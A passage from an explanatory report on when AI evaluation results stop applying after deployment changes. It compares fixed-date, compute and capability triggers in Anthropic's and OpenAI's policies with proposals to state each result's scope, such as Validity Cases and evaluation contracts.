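| January | 1 million | 10 | 100 |
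| Twice as many users of the same kind | 2 million | 10 | 200 |
| Browsing also raises everyone's rate by half | 2 million | 15 | 300 |
| The new users also have twice the rate of the old ones | 2 million | 22.5 | 450 |

The monthly total is now 4.5 times as high as in January, although no one has retrained anything. The January failure rate was still correct for January's users and system.

Under Anthropic's current policy, adding browsing would require an immediate analysis only if it counted as releasing a significantly more capable model. Because the rule applies to models, Anthropic would have to decide whether the same weights with a browser are a new model. Even if they are, harmful cases could rise by half without a significant gain in capability. Doubling the number of users does not by itself trigger any requirement.

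The next Risk Report would have to cover the model, but it could come months after the change. A report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A report published on 1 March that describes the position on 30 January can therefore leave out a tool added on 31 January. The following report isn't due until 1 September, seven months after the change. Anthropic can choose to include newer information, but it doesn't promise that this information will be complete.

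The October 2024 rules would not have worked much better in this case. Nobody trained the model further, so its effective compute stayed the same, and the extra users would not have triggered a new evaluation. A browsing tool would probably have counted as an improvement made after training, but the developer could have waited until six months' worth of improvements had built up before evaluating the model again.

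OpenAI's wording for its cybersecurity threshold suggests a different answer for capability results. January's finding about what the model can do still holds if the test gave the model a browser at least as good as the new one. If the test had no browser, it was already an incomplete measure of the model's full capability. The number of users doesn't affect the capability finding, though the developer needs that number to predict total harm. The failure rate of 10 per 100,000 can't be carried over in the same way, because it describes one product and its users.

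### The case for simple triggers

Outsiders can check whether a company published a report on time by comparing dates, as with the three-day delay in 2024. They would struggle to dispute a company's judgement that a model was not "significantly" more capable. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer can tell whether a deadline was met without seeing usage data or assessing the model.

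Dates are easy to monitor, too. Watching for changes as they happen can take far more resources, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A deadline also doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. If evaluators run new tests on current users when it arrives, they may find a change that no trigger covered.

A compute threshold is nearly as easy for a company to check internally, but easier to get around, because the company can improve a product with better tools and instructions without changing its training compute. One model's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by almost 30 points across nine agent programs.

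With a fixed interval, the developer has to run a review even if nothing important has changed, and can wait months to run one after a great deal has. A shorter interval reduces this delay but, as Anthropic found, can make the tests worse.

### Stating what a result covers

The alternative is to publish each result with the conditions under which it applies. Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution prepare a "Validity Case" before relying on an AI system for a consequential decision. The case would state the exact claim, the people and setting concerned, the time horizon and the evidence. It would also list changes that require revalidation, such as a new model, patient population or workflow, and name someone with the power to suspend use.

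They want regulators to require evaluations to state explicitly which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions they cover. In the browsing case, a January result whose stated configuration had no browser would not cover the new system. The developer would have to revalidate the result or keep browsing switched off wherever the developer relied on it. Doubling the number of users would matter only if the new users fell outside the stated population, as they might in the table's last row.

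Mukundan and colleagues also recommend responding to a failed assumption by suspending the affected use, finding out how far the problem extends, and reconsidering past decisions. They want limits built into the product and staff procedures, because stating them only in a technical document may have little effect on what people do.

The duty would fall on customers as well as developers. A developer can supply evidence about what its model does, but a hospital must show that the evidence fits its own patients and staff. The paper cites a study of 1,298 people given medical scenarios, in which those using a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources. The models had done well when tested alone, so a hospital relying on those results would have expected them to improve accuracy.

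Official texts already contain parts of this approach. The EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems cover testing, the suitability of data for their context, and information for the organisations that use a system. In the United States, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

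Regulators' data can mislead without a statement of its scope. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars. Companies testing cars in California have had to report how often the automated system disengaged and how far the cars drove. But companies choose different routes and conditions, so a lower disengagement rate may reflect easier roads. Federal crash reports are also limited because they don't record how much driving each system did.

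The same mistake is easy to make in the browsing case, where harmful cases double from 100 to 200 a month between the table's first two rows while the rate stays at 10 per 100,000. A trigger set at 150 cases a month would fire even though the January rate still holds, while a trigger based on the rate would not fire despite the doubling in harm. A regulator concerned with total harm needs the case-count trigger, and an evaluator deciding whether to reuse the old rate needs the rate trigger.

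Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that settles such choices before anyone interprets the data. It specifies the capability, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how the records were produced, and the comparison. Developers need to plan for this before release because they may be unable to recover usage data they didn't collect. Developers also usually hold the best data and have an interest in the answer, so Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits and controlled access for independent researchers.

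Neither proposal has a track record. Lin and colleagues call theirs conceptual and leave open how well it would transfer from cars to other systems. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needs testing and that a completed template does not provide assurance by itself. A developer could also describe the covered population so broadly that no new user would fall outside it.

Current reporting falls far short of both standards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Without these details, a reader is unlikely to be able to tell whether a result still applies to a system that has since been given a browser.

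For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely compare it with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Reuel and colleagues argue against making evaluators fill in another form, and instead assemble the records automatically from existing sources. This takes less work, but it can't recover a setting that nobody published.

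### Adding a trigger for the user mix

A developer can use both approaches, and can use g-computation to make the scope statement as easy to check as a date. In the seats example, the firm agreed to run a new trial if uplift was likely to pass 25 points, the level it reaches when newcomers hold half the seats. The firm could publish that share as a limit on the January result and count its newcomers every month. If the mix changes as forecast, newcomers will reach the limit in the second quarter, before a six-month deadline in July.

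This trigger costs almost nothing to run, and an auditor could check it against the licence records. The arrival of free AI tools wouldn't set it off, though, because they don't change the number of newcomers. The firm would still need the July deadline to cover those tools, with a new control group tested on that day.
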